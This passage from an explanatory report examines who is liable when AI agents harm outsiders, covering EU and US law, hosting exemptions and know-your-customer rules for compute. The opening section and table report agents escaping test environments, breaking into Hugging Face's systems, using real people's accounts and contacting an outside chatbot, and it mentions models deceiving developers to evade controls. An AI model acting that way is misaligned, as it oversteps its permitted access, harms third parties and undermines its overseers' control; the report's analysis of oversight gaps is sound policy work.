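More of these cases may exist. In November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, but had publicly reported only 27 incidents. No court has tested these claims, and losing control of an agent doesn't mean it harmed an outsider. But if the numbers are roughly right, the known delays come from a minority of incidents and may not be typical.

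The same complaint describes a much faster response. On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent in a training run got out and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes and knew the agent was its own. But nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two hours until human reviewers stepped in.

The delays below run from the first unauthorised access unless the table gives another starting point.

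| Case (2026) | Who ran the agents, and whose systems they reached | Who noticed first | How the owner came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI, on its own computers; Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face | OpenAI followed up a separate alert and compared credentials with Hugging Face | 9 days until the owner was known, or 7 from the end of the attack |
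| Modal's customer, July | OpenAI; a container on Modal's platform | Apparently Hugging Face | The same comparison | 11 days until the owner was known; 19 until Modal confirmed its customer's part |
| Storage account at "Organization 1", July | OpenAI; a user's account | Apparently OpenAI | OpenAI's investigation of its own alert | 10 to 11 days until OpenAI found the account |
| Hugging Face users' accounts, May | OpenAI; accounts on Hugging Face | A team at OpenAI saw related internet access | OpenAI's report of 26 August | 92 days until publication |
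| Anthropic's tests, from April | Anthropic; three organisations | Unclear | Anthropic's announcement of 30 July | Three to four months from the earliest tests until publication |
| Australian Medicare portal, June | OpenAI; a government portal | Unclear | Unclear | 84 days until the government heard |
| Outside chatbot, 20 September (as alleged) | OpenAI; a chatbot on the internet | OpenAI | OpenAI detected its own agent | Minutes until detection; two more hours until the run stopped |

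## Who is liable in law?

A victim may seek compensation from an agent's owner or, if the owner can't be found, from the host. Liability law decides whether either has to pay. Regulation, by contrast, sets duties that a public authority enforces, usually with fines, whether or not anyone was harmed. The European Union has recently rewritten parts of both. The United States relies mostly on long-standing negligence rules and a few new state laws.

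### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on providers and deployers. According to the European Commission's *Article 3*, a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional activity. The Act's other "operators" are product manufacturers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives.

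A company that only rents out a hall or a machine fits none of these definitions. The landlord and the cloud provider that host the joinery's sandbox did not develop the purchasing agent and do not use it. A host can have a role for another reason, as Google does because it is the provider of its own models. Similarly, a cloud company that sells a finished agent under its own name is that agent's provider, and would be even if it rented every machine from a competitor.

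The joinery is a deployer because it uses the agent. It may also be a provider, because it assembled the agent itself and "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. The company that made the model has its own duties as the provider of a general-purpose model. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the agent and the model as two regulated objects, which may have different providers. It also notes that the Act does not define "agent".

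Most of the demanding duties apply only to high-risk systems. These are systems for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and systems that serve as safety components of products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as lifts. Buying hinges is not a listed use, and Nannini and colleagues classify an agent that processes invoices and triggers payments as high-risk only if it is involved in judging creditworthiness.

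### When duties move along the chain

The European Commission's *Article 25* makes a company the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If the joinery had bought a ready-made office agent from a software company and used it to rank job applicants, the joinery would have become the provider of a high-risk system. The software company would then have had to give the joinery technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and allow it access for testing, unless it had clearly said that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Renting out a machine does not make a company a provider or create these duties.

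The same article requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must specify what information, technical access and other help the provider will get. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that this duty applies to suppliers as well as operators, and that real value chains are often more complex than the roles in the Act suggest.

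Rented computing power is a service, so on a plain reading a host could be one of these suppliers. The Act's explanatory text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88*, suggests a narrower reading, because its examples are training, testing, integration into software and other parts of model development. A sandbox that an agent uses as a tool seems closer to these examples than a bare virtual machine, and the landlord's electricity is presumably not covered.

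Even if hosts are covered, the agreement wouldn't have helped on the night of the hinges. It requires suppliers to inform the AI system's provider, but it doesn't require the provider to tell the host what the agent is for or whom to call.

These duties also do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 25, from 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

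The Omnibus also tightened Article 25. It explicitly included AI models among the supplies that need a written agreement, and it allowed fines for failing to cooperate or to conclude such agreements as required. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported both aims while the changes were still provisional.

The fines go to public authorities, so they do not compensate the shop. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove fault, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the Commission announced in February 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal. A business whose website crashed therefore has to rely on whichever country's national law applies, and a host may have a defence under EU law.

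### The hosting exemption

That defence is in the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries. The law firm Hannes Snellman sets out the conditions in *Chapter II*, its annotated copy of the relevant chapter. A hosting service is not liable for information it stores at a customer's request if it has no actual knowledge of illegal activity or content. For damages claims, the host must also have been unaware of facts that made the illegality apparent. A host that finds out stays protected if it acts "expeditiously" to remove the content or block access to it. *The hosting defence* (Cowper-Coles and Mountain, 2026) describes the exemption as largely unchanged from an EU directive of 2000.

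The DSA also bars governments from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store or to look for signs of illegal activity. An authority can still order monitoring in a specific case, and a court can order a host to end an infringement even if the host owes no damages. A host that loses the exemption isn't automatically liable, because the claimant still has to show that the host is liable under national law.

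Cloud infrastructure services can benefit from the DSA's liability exemptions to the extent that they qualify as hosting, transmission or temporary storage. A host may gain knowledge from its own investigation, or from a notice precise enough for "a diligent economic operator" to recognise the problem. Knowing in a general way that some customers break the law isn't enough.

Article 16 of the DSA requires every hosting service to provide an electronic way for anyone to report illegal content, and to handle the reports in a timely and diligent manner. The cloud provider therefore has to accept the shop's complaint, even though the shop isn't its customer and the contracts give it no such right. But a notice should give the exact electronic location of the offending information, such as a web address. The shop has the IP address the visitor came from and a log of failed payments, which may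 not be enough.

### Is an agent's conduct stored information?

The exemption was easier to apply when customers mainly stored files and web pages. The purchasing agent's program, instructions and session records are information on a disk, and the joinery put most of it there. But the shop's website failed because of what the program did when it ran.

A host would argue that the running program is just the customer's stored information in use. The DSA refers to illegal activity as well as illegal content, and its exemptions cover every type of liability for illegal content. For the agent's outgoing traffic, the host could also rely on the separate protection for "mere conduits". This covers a company that transmits data without starting the transmission, choosing the recipient or changing the contents, and it applies regardless of what the company knows. The cloud provider did none of those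 things, since the joinery's agent chose the shop and wrote the requests.

The shop would reply that renting out a processor is neither storage nor transmission, and that the DSA protects a host only against liability for the customer's information, while the shop's complaint is about the number of requests, not their content. The EU's Court of Justice does not appear to have settled the question. An ordinary cloud provider probably has the better argument, because it was as passive here as it would be when storing a file.

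The model provider has a much weaker claim to the hosting exemption. According to a 2026 article on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, intermediaries handle information provided by a recipient of the service, and generative AI departs from this pattern. The joinery supplied the stock list, but the provider's model produced the decision to try the payment again. The exemption also fails where a provider plays an active role that gives it knowledge of the information or control over it, or where the customer acts under the provider's authority. A company that runs both the model and the agent's loop would find it even harder to present itself as a host.

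### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, holds manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of fault. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while older products remain under a 1985 directive. The new directive expressly treats software as a product, whether customers run it on their own devices or use it over the internet. Someone who develops a product for their own use can also count as its manufacturer, so the joinery might be the manufacturer of its own agent.

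The maker of a defective component is also liable if the product's manufacturer integrated or connected the component, or agreed to someone else doing so, and the component made the whole product defective. Components include "related services", which are digital services connected to a product that needs them to perform at least one of its functions. The directive's explanatory text gives the example of a continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system and excludes internet access because the manufacturer does not control it.

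Hosting falls somewhere between these examples. An online product can't work without the machines it runs on, and its manufacturer chooses the cloud provider and signs the contract. But the same virtual machine could equally run a game or a payroll system, which makes hosting look more like internet access. The first argument seems slightly stronger on the law's wording, but this would rarely matter for a runaway agent, because the cloud provider would be liable only if its own service was defective. In the hinges incident, the machines worked perfectly. Hosting is more likely to count as a defective component when it fails, for instance while running an app that monitors a patient's heart.

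The shop would have no claim under the directive anyway, because only natural persons can claim and lost sales are not covered. The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that the person does not use exclusively for work, and loss of data that the person does not use professionally. If the agent had erased a private customer's family photographs, that customer might have a claim.

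Member states must turn the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Germany's government approved its bill in December 2025, but parliament still had to pass it. If a country misses the deadline, a victim there can't sue a company under the directive alone, because a directive binds states and not private parties. The country's courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they may be unable to read software into a statute that doesn't mention it.

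### Negligence and Section 230 in the United States

In the United States, the shop's most obvious claim is against the joinery, for negligence. The joinery might argue in its defence that AI is unpredictable. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, whose research received funding from Microsoft, makes the general point that legal responsibility for an agent or a machine depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions the user took. Some AI errors may be impossible to foresee, but retrying without limit is a long-known software fault. AWS already recommends circuit breakers for agents, and the shop could use that as evidence of what a careful owner does.

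The type of loss is a bigger obstacle. Many American courts don't award damages in negligence for financial loss, such as a night's missed sales, when nobody was injured and nothing was physically damaged. The shop might instead sue for trespass to chattels, which is intentional interference with movable property, including computers. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court required proof that the interference had damaged the computer system or impaired its working. A crashed website should meet that requirement, but the shop would also have to show that the interference was intentional, and the joinery intended only to buy hinges.

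A claim against a host is harder. American law generally imposes no duty to control what another person does unless the parties have a special relationship, and renting someone a computer is unlikely to create one. An exception is negligent entrustment, which can make a supplier liable if they know, or have reason to know, that the other person is likely to use the thing dangerously, as when an owner lends a car to someone they know is drunk. Courts developed the rule for physical objects, and extending it to rented computing power would be a big step.

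Product liability is no more certain. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says the distinction between products and services is unsettled in American law, and that agents fall on both sides of it. In 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies to proceed where they concerned the design of its app rather than the ideas it expressed. That ruling came early in a case about a teenager's death, and it may not extend to the shop, which lost only money.

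Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 also protects hosts by preventing courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Unlike the DSA's exemption, it generally continues to apply after the service learns about the material. It does not protect a company that is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. *Operational Agency* (2026) calls its application to generative AI contested, because Congress was concerned with services that host other people's content, not services that generate their own. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) says it is also unclear whether agents that summarise content count as platforms or publishers, and argues that legislators will have to decide.

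Both works are about content, but the purchasing agent caused harm through its conduct. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court refused to apply Section 230 to a claim over an app feature that allegedly encouraged speeding, because the claim concerned the product's design and did not treat the company as a publisher. The shop could similarly argue that it is suing over a flood of requests. That argument may defeat the cloud provider's immunity, but the shop would still have to show that the provider owed it a duty.

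### State laws for developers, and one bill for hosts

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that bind developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours. These laws cover a cloud company only if it also develops such models.

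Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so that category would not cover an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face or a crash at a hinge shop. An incident can also be reportable if a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, provided this materially increases catastrophic risk.

California nearly imposed duties on hosts as well. Its legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. The bill would have applied to anyone operating a large computing cluster, whenever a customer used enough computing to train a model above 10^26 operations that cost more than $100 million. The operator would have had to:

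- record the customer's identity, business purpose, means of payment, email address and telephone number;
- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model;
- keep the internet addresses from which the customer used the cluster, with dates and times;
- keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the Attorney General on request;
- be able to shut down promptly everything the customer was using to train or run models.

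This would have given some hosts a telephone number and an off switch, both of which were missing in the hinge incident. But it would have applied only to clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100 chips at the speed used earlier. Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether anyone was using them in risky settings. The joinery's sandbox is a small example of what the bill would have missed.

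### Why a host may prefer not to know

A host's liability can depend on what it knows. Under the DSA, knowledge can end a host's protection from liability, and in negligence law it can help create a duty of care. A host could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to check what its customers are doing. Export law has its own definition of knowledge, with different consequences.

Suppose a platform monitors 10,000 sandboxes, ten of which will harm outsiders unless stopped. It detects eight and stops seven in time. An employee closes the eighth alert by mistake, so the victim in that case can show that the platform had the facts and did nothing. Without monitoring, all ten sandboxes would have caused harm, but no victim could have used an alert as evidence against the platform.

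Legislators have long known that a service can increase its liability by moderating content. In 1991 a federal court found CompuServe, an online service that did not review users' material in advance, not liable for it. In 1995 a New York court treated Prodigy, which screened its message boards, as a publisher of what its users wrote. Congress wrote Section 230 partly to stop punishing services for moderating. *An Analysis of European Data and AI Regulations for Automotive Organizations* (2024) calls the problem the "Good Samaritan paradox" and explains that, under the DSA, a host does not lose its liability exemption merely because it investigates on its own initiative, in good faith and diligently.

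That protects a host's decision to investigate, but not a failure to act on what it finds. The DSA lists a host's own investigations among the ways it can acquire knowledge, so the eighth victim could still have a claim. A host that investigates and acts quickly keeps its exemption, so it has a reason to suspend any customer who sets off an alarm and investigate afterwards. That would hurt a joinery whose agent was behaving properly. To limit such mistakes, the DSA requires reliable tools and safeguards against unjustified removal.

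Deliberate ignorance also doesn't always protect a host. A host facing a claim for damages can lose its DSA exemption if it was aware of facts that made the illegality apparent, even if it never concluded that anything illegal was happening. American courts use similar ideas of constructive knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court treated a company as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was highly likely to be true and took deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A host that deletes complaints unread would risk liability under either approach.

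A host that never installed monitoring is in a much better legal position, because it has no alarming facts to ignore and the DSA does not allow a general duty to look for them. The DSA also does not treat encryption, or a system that prevents users from being identified, as in itself a sign that the host is facilitating crime. Constructive knowledge therefore mainly affects hosts that have already received a warning.

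Victims can provide that warning themselves. The shop only has to email the platform a precise notice, and the platform can then no longer defend itself by saying it hadn't looked. This is probably the best answer to the incentive problem under present law, although it works only once the harm has begun and the victim has found the right company to write to.

Legislators could also narrow the exemption, which is the subject of van de Kerkhof's *To Host or Not to Host*. Van de Kerkhof argues that hosting providers enjoy a seemingly widening exemption despite their importance to public debate and their sophisticated content moderation. Those traits fit a social network far better than a company renting out virtual machines, which may have no moderation system.

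It is unclear how strongly the incentive affects hosts in practice. They already look for some abuse that harms them, such as unpaid bills and attacks on their networks, and no one seems to have measured how much more they would look if the law rewarded it.

### The hinge order in court

The shop rejected the payment for the order, so there was probably no sale. If it had accepted, the joinery would normally be bound by what its agent did within its permissions, but four hundred boxes would surely exceed the $500 limit. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* cites a United Nations model law that makes the user of an automated system responsible for its transactions unless the other side knew, or should have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. The shop might have realised this, because it usually sells the joinery two boxes at a time.

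The table gives the likely position for the crashed website, assuming that the shop is a company and lost only sales.

| Party | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Joinery | The most likely defendant, under national law on fault | The most likely defendant, but many courts would reject a claim for lost sales alone |
| Platform operator | Probably exempt until it has a precise notice or sees that something illegal is happening | Probably no duty at first; the claim is stronger after a warning |
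| Cloud provider | As for the platform, though a complaint should normally go to the company best able to stop the agent | As for the platform, but with a weaker claim |
| Landlord | Stores no information for anyone and did nothing wrong | No duty |
| Model provider | Probably can't claim the hosting exemption for its model's decisions; fault is hard to prove | Section 230 is doubtful, and so is product liability |

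The most promising claim against a hosting platform would be for harm done after it was warned. Suppose the platform received a clear complaint at 3:10 a.m. and could have paused the sandbox at once, but left it running until the joinery opened at 7:00. The shop could argue that almost four hours of the outage were the platform's fault. The platform would answer that several thousand failed orders are odd but not obviously illegal, and a court might agree.

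The shop needs the joinery's name to pursue a claim against it. In the EU, a national court or authority with that power can order a host to identify a customer. In the United States, the shop can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to let it subpoena the cloud provider. The provider would name the platform, and the shop would then need a second subpoena to learn that the platform's customer was the joinery.

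## What would know-your-customer rules for compute do?

A subpoena can reveal a customer's name only if somebody recorded it, and that record is unreliable if nobody checked it. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to verify a customer's identity before opening an account, to help prevent money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Some researchers want similar rules for compute (computing power).

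### From the bank to the data centre

US banks' duties come mainly from the Bank Secrecy Act, which the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 amended. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, enforces them. If the joinery opened an account, the bank would check that the company exists, then look for its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. FinCEN's definition covers anyone with substantial control or at least 25% of the ownership.

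A family joinery that buys timber is low-risk, so the bank would ask it for little more, but the bank would investigate a firm with a hidden owner more closely. Once the account was open, the bank would check whether the payments fitted the business. If the joinery started forwarding large sums from abroad every week, the bank might have to report it.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) adapts these steps for companies that rent out computing power.

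| Step | What a bank does | What a cloud provider would do |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Checks the customer's name and documents | Collects proof of incorporation, the registered address, the directors' names and a tax number, and checks them against government registries |
| Find the owners | Identifies the beneficial owners | Collects the owners' names, dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers |
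| Grade the risk | Looks harder at higher-risk customers | Checks sanctions and export lists, links to countries of concern, unclear funding, and orders far larger than today's leading models need |
| Keep watching | Compares payments with the customer's business | Compares the amount and pattern of computing with the stated purpose |
| Report suspicions | Reports to FinCEN | Reports customers who match a high-risk profile set by the government |

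The provider would also ask generally what the computing is for, and look into anyone the customer sublets it to. Monitoring customers is the hardest step to carry over from banking, because a bank can see the amount and recipient of every payment, while a cloud provider mostly sees how many chips a customer uses and for how long. Egan and Heim accept that a customer's stated purpose can be difficult to verify.

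### A threshold for the largest customers

When Egan and Heim wrote, the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips through the cloud. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on these rentals. They preferred to identify customers and restrict the dangerous ones, because a provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any time, while a country can't recall a chip it has exported.

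The proposal covers providers with enough computing power to train a frontier model, which in practice means a few large cloud companies. It might later extend to companies that use their own data centres. Providers would check only customers whose computing use reached a threshold, initially about the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2. GPT-4 is thought to have cost $50 million to train, so customers at that level could presumably afford to comply.

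In 2023 this threshold would have covered only a handful of models. But the computing used for training was doubling every six to twelve months, and three years at that pace would make the largest training runs 8 to 64 times bigger. Egan and Heim therefore want the government to review the threshold regularly. The government might lower it if developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing, or raise it if society became better at handling them.

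Most customers on this scale negotiate a large order in advance, so the provider would know about them before they started. For the rest, the provider would add up the chip-hours and set alerts at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. If the threshold were the EU's figure of 10^25 FLOP and a customer rented the 1,000 H100 chips described earlier one month at a time, the alerts would come after about five and eight months. If the provider hadn't completed its checks by the tenth month, it would have to cut the customer off.

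This count can overstate the size of a model, because developers experiment before the main training run. Egan and Heim estimate that total use can be two to four times what the main run needs. They don't expect many borderline cases, though, since most customers use far less or far more than the threshold.

A new unit in the US Department of Commerce would run the scheme. It would set the threshold and the high-risk profiles with advice from industry, and could order a provider to stop serving a customer who broke the rules. Egan and Heim also suggest fines, as well as rewards for whistleblowers, partly because officials would know much less about the technology than the companies they regulate.

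*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a stricter version in which regulators would inspect providers' customer records, usage logs and system settings. Governments could link these checks to licences or to a mechanism for pausing AI development.

### Four jobs for the provider

Egan and Heim also helped write *Governing Through the Cloud*, which fits customer checks into a broader scheme. The paper gives providers four roles: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules.

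Securing a system means protecting the model and its data from thieves. Providers already do this fairly well against opportunists, but Heim and colleagues doubt that ordinary measures would stop government-backed hackers. Securing the system would not have helped with the hinges, because nobody broke in.

Record keeping would have helped more, since a provider that logs who rented which machine, and when, can help investigators trace an incident to a person or company. Heim and colleagues consider this highly feasible because providers already hold much of the information for billing. Their proposal would often let providers keep the records private until an authority had legal grounds to request them. This protects customers but does little to help a shop while its website is down.

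Verification takes more work. The provider would check that customers are who they claim to be and that they use the machines as they declared. It would use spot checks for lower risks and perhaps continuous monitoring for higher ones. The provider can do some of this checking without reading any files, by estimating the amount and type of computing.

Enforcement ranges from slowing a customer's work to closing the account. Heim and colleagues give one example of disabling an AI system that behaves like a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Providers can easily close an account, but they cannot yet single out a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. In the joinery's chain, the cloud provider would cut off the whole sandbox platform by closing the account.

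Heim and colleagues worry about cases in which the AI developer owns the computers or has close financial ties to the company that does. Both may then want to hide a violation, so the government might need its own inspectors. For the tests behind the Hugging Face attack, an ordinary customer check would have required OpenAI to verify its own company registration.

### What banks' experience suggests

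According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce banks' know-your-customer reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, but so did evasion. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers split their money into smaller amounts, a practice called structuring, which later became a crime. Others hid behind shell companies, which exist mainly on paper and can conceal their real owners.

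The rules are also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an industry estimate that fighting financial crime cost financial institutions $40.7 billion in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. These figures include more than KYC and come from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products. The US budget for 2024 allocated $229 million to FinCEN, so private companies seem to bear nearly all the cost. In *The Know-Your-Customer Agentic AI Revolution*, Fantini, Rigoni and colleagues (2025) call banks' work on KYC and monitoring "far from efficient", although their employer, Boston Consulting Group, has an interest in helping banks change it.

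None of this shows how much crime the rules prevent. The Bank of Boston case shows that penalties can make companies file reports, but more reports don't necessarily mean less money laundering. For cloud providers, the most useful lesson is probably that a duty to keep records achieves little until someone checks them. Hosts gain little from stopping a customer's agent, so they would have no more reason than the early banks to comply voluntarily.

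### Objections and replies

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, and a company can count as the government's agent if a law requires it to search for evidence. In *Compute Monitoring*, a student article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Lu (2025) argues that compute rules could therefore be unconstitutional if they required providers to read customers' encrypted files.

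Payment and usage records are different. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect the telephone numbers a person had dialled, because the telephone company recorded them for its own business. Lu expects courts to treat usage logs the same way. The law on encrypted cloud data is less settled. Lu thinks customers can reasonably expect privacy, but the legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption does not create such an expectation.

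The First Amendment also limits what the government can make a company say. Lu thinks providers could be required to report that a customer used a certain number of chips for a month, because they already know this fact. A duty to judge whether a customer's model could help hackers would be more doubtful, and an order to write software that defeats the provider's own encryption would probably fail. Lawmakers can avoid most of these problems by asking only for facts that providers already hold. The telephone number of an agent's owner, for example, would be easy to report. But Lu concedes that the easiest facts to collect may reveal little about danger.

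Foreign law causes other difficulties. The European Court of Justice has overturned two arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, and European governments may object if American providers report on European customers. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, say that some US allies already feel too dependent on American cloud companies. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report to the customer's own government instead, which could share some of the information. They also point out that data-protection law mainly protects people, while their proposal concerns a few large companies. That argument wouldn't work for small agents, whose owners include sole traders and hobbyists.

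Small providers may find the rules too expensive, and Heim and colleagues warn that this could strengthen the largest cloud companies. Microsoft, which called for KYC rules in 2023, could afford them more easily than most of its competitors. A high threshold would mostly solve this problem, because a provider too small to train a frontier model would have no customers to check. Without the threshold, the cost would be serious. If one manual check cost $20, checking the joinery would cost the platform as much as it charges for about 180 hours of a typical sandbox. Egan and Heim suggest light checks for all customers who rent basic computing power and thorough ones only for the largest.

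A large customer could also split its work among several providers to stay below the threshold, just as bank customers split their deposits. Heim and colleagues reply that each new generation of models tends to need about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold were just above the current generation, someone training the next one would need more than ten providers to avoid reaching it, and few companies have enough chips. Providers could also compare customer lists. Competition law may restrict this, but a cryptographic method called private set intersection lets two companies identify their shared customers without revealing the others.

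These replies don't help with a small agent, which fits on one cheap machine and can easily move to another host.

Customers and providers could also move to a country with weaker rules. Egan and Heim want an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards for banks and publishes lists of countries that fail to meet them. The United States could refuse to sell advanced chips to countries that would not take part. Heim and colleagues warn that this could hurt American chip makers, and it would work only while the United States and its partners stayed ahead in chip technology.

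A rule could require resellers to carry out the same checks, as a 2024 US proposal would have done. This seems reasonable for a company that resells someone else's virtual machines. But a sandbox platform sells its own service, so it might not count as a reseller unless the rule clearly included it.

Privately owned machines are the hardest case, because someone who runs an open-weight model at home has no provider to check their identity. Egan and Heim leave open covering companies that sell hardware or use their own data centres, but they have very large amounts of computing in mind. They accept that some dangerous models need much less and leave those to other safeguards. Checks might catch a developer training a large open-weight model, but not the people who later download it. Many people have good reasons to download such models, as Hugging Face's investigators did in July when commercial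 models refused to read the attack records.

### A verified customer with a badly behaved agent

The joinery would pass every know-your-customer check because it is a real company with a real address, its owners are easy to find, and it isn't on any sanctions list. It would still pass after its agent crashed the shop's website. OpenAI would also have passed in July 2026, since nobody doubted that it was a genuine AI company doing AI research.

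KYC can establish who a customer is. People may also behave better if they know investigators can find them. But the joinery's hinge order was an accident, so there was no bad intent to discourage. Even with a verified name, the platform wouldn't know that the agent had a $500 limit or was supposed to buy two boxes of hinges.

The name a cloud provider collects under these rules might be the wrong one, because the provider's customer on record is the sandbox platform, which may have thousands of customers of its own. Egan and Heim's list of possible requirements would give the provider the home addresses of the platform's board members, but not a telephone number for whoever is on call. Providers often have a number anyway, according to Heim and colleagues, but it may belong to the person who pays the bills.

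The purchasing agent would also stay far below the threshold. In any case, Egan and Heim mostly leave aside the computing used to run finished models, and Heim and colleagues exclude services that sell access to ready-made models, such as the joinery's model provider.

Egan and Heim do consider agents in a footnote. They say an AI model might try to rent more computing power, perhaps to copy itself, and they want checks that whoever opens an account is a legitimate legal entity. These checks could stop an agent from signing up under an invented name. They wouldn't have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because those agents broke into a container and used real people's accounts.

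### What a host would need to ask about an agent

Rules for agents would need a different trigger. Heim and colleagues briefly suggest four factors for judging AI systems in use: whether they handle customers' data, how widely they operate, how much access they have to the outside world, and whether they can act with little supervision. The joinery's purchasing agent is small, but it can spend money on the internet overnight with no one supervising it, so a rule based on the last two factors would cover it.

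Checking agents as well as customers is already called "Know Your Agent". Ayers (2026), in *AI agents could be worth $236 billion by 2034*, promotes it as a successor to KYC that would combine identity and safety rules. He runs Socure, a company that sells identity checks. Gorelov, in *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'*, argues that banks need new rules for verifying agents that check balances and move money for customers. Gorelov is concerned with the bank an agent visits, whereas the host needs to know when to stop an agent and whom to contact.

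The table shows what a platform might ask, with invented answers from the joinery.

| Question | The joinery's answer | How it would help on the night of the hinges |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the agent going? | The joinery, with its registration number | The platform could pass the complaint to the right company |
| Who can stop it at any hour? | A director, with a mobile number, and a deputy | Somebody would answer before seven |
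| What is it for? | Buying supplies from suppliers' websites | Staff could tell that the agent was not meant to be testing the shop's website |
| What may it do? | Spend up to $500 an order, but not open accounts or rent machines | A much larger order would be a clear mistake |
| How active is it normally? | Up to 30 order attempts a night | The platform could investigate the thirty-first attempt, or at least the three-hundredth |
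| Where does the program that calls the model run? | In the sandbox | The platform would know that stopping the sandbox stops the run |
| May the platform pause it before calling? | Yes | Nobody would need to wait for the director to wake up |

The platform should ask these questions, because it deals with the joinery directly. The cloud provider would only need a phone number that someone at the platform answers at night, and the platform's promise to act on complaints. The landlord would need the same from the cloud provider.

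A platform could check the joinery's identity and ring the mobile number, but it would have to take most of the other answers on trust, and a criminal would lie. Even so, the answers would make monitoring easier. Instead of guessing how many visits to a website are too many, the platform could compare the traffic with the joinery's own figure, much as a bank compares payments with a customer's stated business. It wouldn't have to read any files to do this. If a customer had lied, the platform would also have a good reason to close the account.

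A single platform may start billions of sandboxes, so asking these questions about each one would be impractical. The platform could instead ask once for each agent and again when the owner changes the agent's permissions. Some owners would forget to update their answers, so the platform might also need to test the emergency number occasionally.

Know-your-customer questions work only while an agent stays on machines its owner rented. They would not have helped Hugging Face, whose attackers were using someone else's container.

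## What must providers ask of their customers today?

No federal law makes American cloud providers verify the identity of every customer. Sanctions law forbids them to serve certain people and companies, so large providers check names against official lists, but a provider can usually open an account without finding out who controls it. The Department of Commerce proposed to change this in 2024. The rule it brought into force in November 2026 instead requires companies that sell and operate American AI chips abroad to find out whether they are serving a company from China or another country under a US arms embargo.

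### The 2024 proposal

In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, proposed rules for American companies that sell infrastructure as a service (IaaS). Each provider would have had to collect its foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and the IP addresses they logged in from, as part of a customer identification programme. It would also have had to identify their beneficial owners and make its foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers whose orders could let them train a large AI model capable of helping hackers.

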